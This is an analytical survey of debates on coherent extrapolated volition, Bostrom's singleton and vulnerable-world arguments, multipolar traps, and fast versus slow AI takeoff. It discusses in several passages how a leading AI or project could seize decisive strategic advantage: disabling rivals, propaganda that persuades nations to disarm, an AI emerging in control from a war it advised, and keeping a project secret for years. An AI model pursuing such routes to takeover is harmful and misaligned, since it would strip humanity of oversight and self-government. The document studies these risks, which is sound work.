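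CEV counts all living humans, which excludes animals, the dead and future generations. Arbital defends this as a natural place for people to settle without a fight, and adds that anyone left out can still benefit if the living would want it. A commenter on that page disagreed. A rich person might prefer weights based on present influence, and a person with many children might prefer to count future generations. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. These are the people best placed to cause conflict, so equal weights seem poorly suited to avoiding it.

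How the AI combines wishes matters as much as whose wishes it counts. The Arbital entry borrowed Bostrom's proposal for handling moral uncertainty, a parliament in which rival ethical theories bargain and spend their influence on the questions they care about most. A small group of vegans could then protect animals, because most people would not care enough to oppose them. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg, who has written several critiques of CEV, showed that this gives cruel people too much bargaining power. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the others would create a heaven for all, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth +1, the value of a random dictator to an ordinary person is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing.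 The ordinary 99% would therefore give up everything they hoped to gain in exchange for a promise of no hell.

In a 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to drop the random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw affects only one way of combining wishes, but it shows that a detail that looks technical and fair can determine the outcome.

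### Checking the answer

Yudkowsky was reluctant to let the programmers inspect the predicted outcome before switching the system on, because any good future will contain something that horrifies people today. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, partly because of things that had improved. Programmers who saw the outcome might be tempted to overrule humanity, but without any check they might miss a fatal error. As a compromise, he proposed a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would inspect the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

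A yes-or-no answer limits the programmers' influence but leaves open how the judge should decide. A failed extrapolation and one that reflects moral progress could look equally shocking, and the judge has only present-day values to assess them by.

The entry proposes a stronger remedy for a selfish majority. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition. It would then extrapolate the combined volition of the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, and use it to approve or reject the first result. After a rejection, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' volition would judge the new result, and a second rejection would shut the system down. This would protect the tortured minds of the 80/20 example, but it would also give the contributors a veto that nobody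 else has, so CEV would no longer quite treat them as ordinary voters.

### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that Yudkowsky's small institute could build advanced AI before rivals such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. He predicted that the government would take over the project if the institute succeeded, and cited the official attempt to suppress Wisconsin professor George Davida's 1977 patent application for an encryption device. His most damaging point was that if a CEV system found no agreement and shut itself down, it would do nothing to stop other people from building a superintelligence by other means.

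Hibbard also asked what values would guide the AI while it was still learning, before it could compute anyone's volition. He thought intelligence depends on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that somebody must choose. He preferred to train AI directly on expressions of human happiness, and said a superintelligence could surely tell a happy person from a drawing of a smile. This misses Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might know the difference and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. Still, the question about early values was a good one, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* leaves it to the technical side of Friendly AI, which it does not discuss.

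His remaining objections are weaker. He objected that CEV assumes a final state for human history, but Yudkowsky did not expect humanity to use it forever. He also cited Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. But the theorem does not show that a particular property of a particular program, such as the stability of its goals, is among them.

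### From first plan to distant goal

Yudkowsky's later position concedes much of Hibbard's practical case. The Arbital entry reserves CEV for builders who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets, and says it should not be the goal of anyone's first attempt. The builders would need an AI that can learn what people mean by their instructions, and would then have to explain terms as vague as "know more" to it. If human-level AI is 20 years away or less, the entry recommends starting with a limited AI that performs a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The parties could agree in advance to use a second AI for CEV. The fairness of CEV would then depend on whether those who controlled the first AI kept their word, and the entry mentions commitment mechanisms and checks and balances without working them out.

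By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for far less. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

Yudkowsky still supports the idea. *Aligned to whom?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes CEV as "our own stab" at its title question and still recommends including all living humans. But he and Soares consider the subject a distraction for now, since nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal. They also think it is harmful to treat superintelligence as a prize whose winner decides what to do with it, because that belief encourages a race. They want an international ban first, and they do not want disagreements over CEV to delay it.

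In 2026 the argument on LessWrong turned to what would happen if an AI extrapolated just one person's volition. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026), who runs the site, argued that dictators commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and that most of them, if secure and given time to reflect, would want a world full of flourishing people. He concluded that it would be better for somebody to win the race to an aligned superintelligence than for nobody to. He still wanted broad representation, partly to avoid rewarding whoever raced fastest. Some readers replied that many people enjoy cruelty for its own sake and might still enjoy it after any amount of reflection. One rated a future under Putin's control as worse than extinction.

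Nobody in this dispute had much evidence. Under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but put the risk of such a person taking control as high as about 10%, because power attracts them. The commenter also expected that solving alignment would probably produce an AI that follows instructions. Such an AI would carry out a ruler's decisions even if he hadn't reflected on them, which weakens Habryka's reassurance about the ruler's extrapolated volition.

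## Bostrom's case for a singleton: coordination and evolution

Yudkowsky wanted a single overseer mainly because he expected some AI to eventually turn on the others. Bostrom started from the more ordinary problem that independent powers can ruin things for everyone without malice, because each may gain from doing what harms them all. He worked on this idea in papers and a book from the early 2000s to 2019, and became more cautious about its implications.

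### Four problems for a world of rivals

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve but a world of independent powers might not. The most familiar is arms races, which cost a great deal even when no war follows. A race in more powerful weapons, perhaps based on nanotechnology, could end in extinction.

Space colonisation could become a similar race. Bostrom relies here on Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which models settlers at the edge of an expanding civilisation competing to reach new resources. The lineages that use the most resources for speed come to dominate the edge, leaving less for better uses.

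Bostrom worries about inequality because one state, group or person might gain a decisive lead in technology and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. He admits that the winner might then form a singleton, which makes this an odd item for the list, but a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more evenly.

The last problem, harmful evolution, gets only a few lines in the note because Bostrom had given it a paper of its own.

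Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, a state that ruins its economy falls behind its competitors. Its people can emigrate, its neighbours can invade, and its reformers can copy better-run societies. A bad singleton would face none of these outside pressures, and surveillance and mind control might keep it in power forever. Later critics made this danger central to their case. Some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy, and creating one by force could start a war.

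Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce the first hazard. But a bad singleton would have no reason to do so, even though its people are the ones who would need the variety. Extinction from an arms race, however, would be just as permanent as a bad singleton. The note gives no estimate of which is more likely, so it doesn't settle whether a singleton is worth the risk.

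### Selection against consciousness and leisure

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants. So far that has included creatures that feel and play, but he described two ways this could change.

In one scenario, people have uploaded their minds into computers and can copy and edit them. Someone finds that a specialist program does arithmetic better than the part of his mind that does it, so he buys the program and deletes that part. He then does the same for language and planning. Those who outsource the most earn the most and make the most copies of themselves. If consciousness depended on the old, integrated mind, it would gradually disappear while the economy kept growing.

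In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up everything they enjoy. Some biologists explain much of the effort people put into humour, art, sport and courtship as display, which is useful because a sickly or stupid person can't fake it. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort would have no use for such displays. The most successful minds might do nothing but dull, repetitive work.

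Small differences in growth are enough to produce this result, even if no group attacks another. Suppose two populations start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year while the other, which takes more holidays, grows by 9%. After 100 years the second makes up about 29% of the total, and after 500 years about 1%.

Bostrom proposed changing the incentives in this competition, for example by taxing the reproduction of minds that exist only to multiply and subsidising those whose lives are worth living. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and lose influence to them. The policy would therefore have to cover everyone who could compete, which is why he thought only a singleton could carry it out. It would also have to begin while its supporters still had the power to impose it.

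The logic is sound, but nobody knows whether its main assumption is true. Consciousness may be an efficient way to organise a mind, in which case competition would preserve it. Minds with foresight could also protect leisure to some extent, by working as hard as their rivals during a period of expansion and resting afterwards, if they still valued leisure by then.

Bostrom returned to the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on multipolar outcomes. If employers can copy digital workers as easily as software, wages will fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which may be far less than a human being needs to live on. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s as machines took over their work. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and those who do could become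 very rich in a fast-growing economy. Digital minds would probably lack this protection. They could multiply until their average income barely covered the cost of running them, as the economist Thomas Malthus thought human populations tended to do. At worst, the result would be "a Disneyland without children", a rich and advanced economy with nobody there to enjoy it.

He also doubted that a world of many powers would last. Human firms and states become harder to manage as they grow, partly because their members have their own interests. An organisation staffed by copies that all want the same thing would avoid much of this difficulty and could grow much larger. The remaining powers might then merge, by conquest or by treaty, so a singleton could still form long after the takeoff.

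### Moloch and the Gardener

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought these ideas to a much wider audience. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) called such situations multipolar traps, in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Once some do, the others must follow or lose, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but worse off. Alexander named the force behind the traps after Moloch, a god who demanded child sacrifice, as he appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

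One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, everyone earns nothing again.

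Alexander asked why such traps had not already destroyed everything people value. He answered partly that societies have had resources to spare, that physical limits restrict what competitors can do to one another, and that people sometimes coordinate. He expected technology to weaken many of these protections. A strict government could suppress the traps within its borders, but it would probably lose to foreign rivals that did not. He concluded that humanity needed a "Gardener", an entity with power over everything that would optimise for human values, and he drew hope from *Superintelligence* that people could build one.

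Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish goes a long way towards letting niceness win. How much it helps depends on the trap. A fish farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If he valued each dollar of theirs at five cents, he would count their loss as only about $50 and still switch it off. He would have to value each dollar at about 30 cents to keep it on. A little goodwill could do more if it led the farmers to make a rule and check each other's filters, and a lake with 1,000 farms could probably manage that without a singleton.

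The examples don't justify a solution as drastic as the Gardener, since ordinary laws already deal with many of them. The Gardener makes more sense for rivals with no government above them. The imagery of Alexander's essay has lasted. *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traced the name of a newly publicised AI paper back to the essay.

### How much power a singleton would need

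A singleton might not have to be superintelligent to take over much of the accessible universe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, which *Superintelligence 8* (2014), another of Grace's chapter summaries, restates. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could achieve such a takeover. "Wise" means patient and alert to threats to its existence, and "singleton" here means internally coordinated and without opponents.

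The threshold appears to be low. Human intelligence is enough to pass it, and so are some skill sets that are strong in only a few areas. A patient singleton that avoids fatal mistakes can spend thousands of years on a problem. According to Grace's summary, it could eventually reach resources for at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives at roughly 10²⁷ operations each.

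If this is right, humanity's main weakness is a lack of coordination and patience, and more powerful technology will not fix that. But the definition leaves out opponents and foolishness, which are the hard parts, so it cannot show that only a singleton could succeed. Several powers that avoided destroying one another would also have plenty of time, as long as they kept avoiding it.

Bostrom also proposed a common good principle, which says that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could still make a profit under this principle. A firm could promise, for instance, to share profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, equally among everyone. Such a promise costs little while profits that large seem unlikely. He imagined that developers could adopt the principle voluntarily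 at first and that governments could write it into law later.

He linked this to collaboration between projects, because rivals who expect a share of the benefits have less reason to race and more time for safety work. The principle does not specify who decides, so a single company could satisfy it while keeping all the power. The public would then depend on the company's continued goodwill.

### The vulnerable world

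In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extended the coordination argument from AI to technology in general. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided drawing one so far through luck.

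Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he meant by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could have tried to close every physics department, but someone would have worked out the secret. They could have confiscated glass and batteries, but only after people had destroyed several cities, and they would have needed informers, house raids and summary executions to enforce the ban.

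The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

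- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

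Bostrom distinguished four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors gain by using a hugely destructive technology. The Cold War would have been far more dangerous if either side could have wiped out the other's missiles and submarines in one attack.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): very many people each gain from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the expected warming is 15 or 20°C where scientists now expect about 3°C.
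- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden flaw, and people who use it in good faith cause a disaster. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. That mistake was survivable.

He considered four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping technological progress would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, though slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up protective technology could buy time. Changing people's motives would not help much with Type-1 dangers. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number needed to cause devastation could be anywhere from one to many thousands. If that number is equally likely to fall within any power of ten, over a range of three to six powers,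 halving the group covers only 0.3 of one power, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

That leaves policing and global governance. As an extreme form of policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI watches the feeds and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with dangers that states themselves create and force reluctant states to police their own people. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, one careless state would be enough for a disaster.

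Neither remedy does much about Type-0 dangers, which Bostrom defines as cases in which the main actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated. A singleton could make the same mistake, with nobody outside it to object. Surveillance on this scale might also radicalise some people and add to the apocalyptic residual.

Nobody knows whether the urn holds the fatal item, and Yudkowsky's deck of cards has the same weakness. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Our failure to detect other civilisations doesn't help answer the question either. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the paper with a passage from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought it premature to conclude that advanced civilisations must be rare or must destroy themselves.

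Bostrom is also more cautious about remedies than the paper's reputation suggests. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. His most practical argument for building a surveillance system in advance is that it takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Building one early and leaving it mostly idle creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He hopes that designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve each use.

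### Can treaties do the job?

The step from "some problems need global coordination" to "the world needs a singleton" is the weakest in Bostrom's case, because states have solved some of these problems by treaty. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, without a supreme authority. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for the change. Bostrom mentions the protocol, and he also credits treaties with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine states.

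Bostrom points to the failure of nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers knew for decades that they might annihilate each other, and scrapping most of their weapons would have made them safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but they made only limited cuts. An earlier attempt to prevent the arms race also failed when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international agency, and the Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* says the Soviets refused because they knew the other members would outvote them.

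Another commenter argued in 2014 that AI would be harder still to control. A bomb programme needs conspicuous factories, but he thought AI research needed only computers and a few people, whom a state could hide in a basement. He suggested that a clever state would campaign for a ban and then break it in secret. Today's leading AI systems depend on data centres that use as much power as a city, which are easier to find, but smaller projects are still hard to detect.

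Treaties work best when members can detect cheating, when cheating gains them little, and when a single violation cannot ruin everything. The Montreal Protocol met all three conditions well, since only a few firms made most of the chemicals and substitutes soon appeared. Arms control meets them less well, and a ban on a weapon that a small laboratory could build in secret would meet them worst. The evolutionary problem is probably the best argument for a singleton, because any region that stays outside the rules can eventually outgrow the rest. It is also the most speculative of the four problems and the one that leaves the most time to find another solution. The case for a singleton in space is doubtful, since it would have as much trouble as a treaty organisation in enforcing rules across many light years.

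Much of the disagreement is about the word "singleton". As Bostrom uses it in *Superintelligence*, a treaty system that enforced itself well enough would be a singleton. In that sense, the claim that the world needs a singleton means little more than that it needs effective coordination, which is no reason to prefer a ruler or an all-powerful AI to a treaty with inspectors. His original definition, which includes control over tax and territory, requires much more than the argument in his 2019 paper does. He writes there that the necessary institutions would have to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but need not make states cooperate on other things. He adds that, for the purposes of this argument, a single dominant superpower would do just as well, though he does not claim that it would be legitimate.

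Bostrom took one of his four problems from Hanson's model, but Hanson himself distrusts world government. In 2008 he worried that trying to create a singleton might start a war. He has since argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large organisations tend to decay. Firms, empires and software all become rigid with age, and younger rivals normally replace them, but a world government would have no rivals. Such a government might also forbid anyone to settle other stars, since distant colonies would escape its control. This would prevent the burning of the cosmic commons, but only by keeping humanity from reaching them.

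He is also less troubled by the evolutionary argument. He expects competition to push most of our descendants back towards subsistence, as it did most of our ancestors, but he doesn't think poor lives are bad. This addresses the fear of a future without luxuries, but not the fear of a future without consciousness, since nobody would be there to be content.

Bostrom had already noted that a singleton, unlike a stagnating state, has no neighbours to learn from, so he and Hanson agree about the mechanism but differ over how much to fear it. Decay is slow, and a singleton above the sustainability threshold could survive a long period of bad government, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered plague leaves no chance to try again. But the threshold applies only to a singleton that stays wise, and Hanson's view is that it probably would not.

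## Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's arguments about coordination and evolution give reasons to want a singleton. Many early writers also expected one to appear whether or not anyone wanted it, because they thought an AI able to improve itself would turn a small lead over its rivals into an overwhelming one.

### How a takeoff could speed up

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

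rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system, the project building it and researchers elsewhere. At first the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next.

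If recalcitrance stays constant after the crossover and the system devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also worked out a faster case, in which a constant amount of outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months before the crossover. This requires recalcitrance to fall as capability rises. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is about a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, so it must fail before then. Bostrom offered this case only as an illustration.

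Bostrom had two main reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A system that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. There might also be a "hardware overhang", with enough computers already in the world to run a vast number of copies of the right software as soon as somebody wrote it.

The first reason has weakened since 2014. Bostrom applied it to a system that reached human level before absorbing the world's text, but today's language models read much of the internet during training, long before they match people at everything. The second reason still partly holds. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which a project can't quickly multiply by a thousand, but the same computers can then run a great many copies of the model. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one,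 but admitted that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave.

### What a lead is worth

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is sufficient for complete world domination. Whether the leading project gains this advantage depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both developed, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads. The second country followed the first by 1 to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would therefore probably end before the second project began its own. If takeoffs lasted decades, several projects could go through them at the same time.

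A given lead produces a larger capability advantage when takeoff is faster. If two projects both double their capability every *T* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.04 times | 1.2 times | 4.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 90 times |
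| 12 months | 1.6 times | 8 times | 67 million times |

A three-month lead is a modest advantage in the middle column and possibly a decisive one in the last. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. It grows when doubling times shrink, because the leader reaches the faster stage first.

Bostrom gave the example of two projects that each need a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more after it. If one starts six months before the other, their takeoffs overlap, but the leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the crossover. He compared them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first starts down the other side.

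The calculation leaves out several things. Followers can copy the leader, which shortens *L*. Progress will eventually slow as it nears physical limits, letting the follower catch up, so the leader must turn its advantage into lasting control before then, for instance by disabling its rivals. Capability also doesn't immediately become power, because an AI that is 90 times better at research still needs time to build things such as factories.

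KatjaGrace's 2014 summary of this chapter estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Commenters debated how large the advantage would have to be, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold gain takes about 13 doublings. If the rest of the world stood still, these would take nearly four and a half years at four months per doubling, which would give governments plenty of time to react, but only about six months at two weeks per doubling.

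Another commenter thought this set the bar too high, since a project could steal resources or take control of a few armies without outproducing everyone. Others cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Critics pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spaniards' success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could also find allies, and might emerge in control from a world war between human factions it had been advising. The Spanish conquests show that a small force can win without outproducing its enemy, but they are weaker evidence about what superior technology can do alone.

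### Would the leader use it?

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not use it to eliminate its rivals. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, did advocate threatening or launching a first strike.

Bostrom listed reasons why human organisations hold back from seizing more power. Conquest is expensive, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding tenfold. Some leaders accept moral limits, and most know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 seize power and disenfranchise the rest, 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the other 25, so each has a reason to defend the existing rules.

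Bostrom thought most of these restraints would be weaker for a superintelligent AI. It might value every additional resource as much as the last, understand the consequences better, and have no factions. Great technological superiority would also reduce the harm of taking control, for example if the leader could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. Bostrom imagined a leader persuading other nations to disarm through brilliantly designed propaganda, and doubted that there would be a cogent moral objection if the result were a fair and representative world government. But if people can't resist the propaganda, their agreement does little to make the new government legitimate.

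Scott Alexander took up the nuclear comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post about a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress that he helped to write. He argued that a true superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, as the first nuclear weapons did, and a strong incentive to use it, perhaps for a bloodless regime change. He added that a rival who saw this coming would have to surrender or try something desperate. The incentive is plausible, but in the one historical case he relies on, the leading country gave up its advantage. An AI acting on its own might show less restraint, as might a government that expected to win without bloodshed.

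The definition also excludes some AIs that would be just as bad for everyone else. For example, an AI could destroy civilisation, and itself in the process, without ever dominating the world.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts on "foom", their word for a very fast takeoff. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to keep improving its own tools in secret until it can take over the world. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own inventions to make better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders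 and users.

Yudkowsky replied in "Total Nano Domination" that Engelbart had depended too much on other people. Engelbart's laboratory bought its chips and electricity, so its inventions couldn't improve either. A group that did everything itself would gain more from each improvement. Yudkowsky considered a hundred groups racing to build self-copying microscopic machines, one of which succeeds a week before the others. By one estimate, some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But he argued that the winners would still have to design weapons, that self-copying would probably arrive by degrees, and that other countries would still have nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

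He thought uploaded human minds would be more dangerous. If they ran at 10,000 times human speed, a 50-minute lead would give the leader's uploads almost a year to do research, some of it on making themselves faster. He didn't expect this to happen, and he granted that the first uploads would give no special advantage if computers were too slow to run them quickly. He used the example to argue that races become less stable as the racers bring their supply chains and then their research in-house. He expected AI to be worse still, partly because AI projects would have less in common and would find it harder to trade discoveries.

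Hanson's reply, "Dreams of Autarky", drew on an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists consistently exaggerate how independent future groups will be, whether they imagine space colonies, desktop factories or a small team that suddenly outgrows the world. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and these remain far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary computer does its own difficult calculations instead of sending them to distant specialist machines. That example is weaker now, because most people who use AI send their requests to data centres full of specialised chips.

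"Total Tech Wars" made a different objection. Hanson argued that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, and that people can treat almost any major technology as one. He thought governments had wasted a great deal of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first. Yudkowsky disliked the word "war" and responded by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape:

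- Progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates, even if the competitors keep their discoveries to themselves.
- Progress is steep enough that one competitor will dominate if they don't share, but nobody will if they do.
- Progress contains cliffs, so that even after sharing, someone makes a discovery that gives them the option of taking over the world.

He wrote that beliefs can be self-fulfilling only in the second landscape. He placed nanotechnology there and AI in the third. This was the clearest statement of the disagreement, but he had not yet shown that the cliffs exist, and Hanson asked him for an argument that they do.

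In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view and explained which parts he couldn't accept. He had the most trouble with the idea that an AI might double its abilities in an hour, far faster than earlier trends suggested and too quickly for other teams to catch up or respond. He doubted that researchers would soon find an architecture good enough for this, or that one measure of "smarts" could describe very different AIs. He also thought an AI's creators might slow its growth near human level to see what it wanted. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected that a few deep insights would matter most and that one project could use them with little outside help.

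Their disagreement about values was narrower. Hanson accepted that if all of Yudkowsky's premises were true and nobody could stop other AI projects, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to build a friendly AI first, and he said he might well join such an effort. But he didn't share Yudkowsky's horror of a future without a singleton, and worried more about the conflict that creating one might cause. Yudkowsky wanted a single order even if takeoff was slow, and suggested that uploads could then set up a constitutional system controlled by majority vote.

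In *What I Think, If Not Why*, another 2008 post, he also wrote that his argument did not need a takeoff of a week and that two years would do. One commenter objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The argument therefore depended much less on extreme speed and more on secrecy.

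### Slow takeoff and AI services

Ten years later, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave the most influential version of the gradualist case. Christiano argued that because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. That earlier AI would already transform the world, producing nearly as much economic growth and military power as its successor. The first superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world full of strong AI systems, which would make the rest of the world much harder for its owner to conquer. As the EA Forum (2020) notes in its entry on decisive strategic advantage, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

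Christiano also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, whereas the world economy has recently grown by about 3%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of their long argument, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

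Yudkowsky instead expected the economy to grow at perhaps 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. The main disagreement is over whether almost-superintelligent AI would spread widely enough to change the balance of power before a stronger system arrived. Christiano's claim that a slightly weaker AI would come first is persuasive, since people usually build worse versions first. It is less certain that the weaker AI would spread in time, because a company might have it for only a few months, and businesses, armies and regulators may take years to adopt a new technology. World output could therefore fail Christiano's test even if AI research had advanced smoothly.

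Smooth progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's post about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one next to it. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Whether a few months' lead would be decisive depends on how much capability changes in those months. The EA Forum entry also lists Kokotajlo's 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

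Eric Drexler, whose work on nanotechnology had been the starting point for "Total Nano Domination", questioned whether there would be a single self-improving agent at all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform particular tasks. Some of those tasks are parts of AI research, such as designing, training and testing new systems. As AI takes them over, the technology improves faster, but the improvement happens across many systems and not inside one mind. An agent that rewrites itself has no special role, and by the time somebody builds one, the world would probably already have services as capable as it is.

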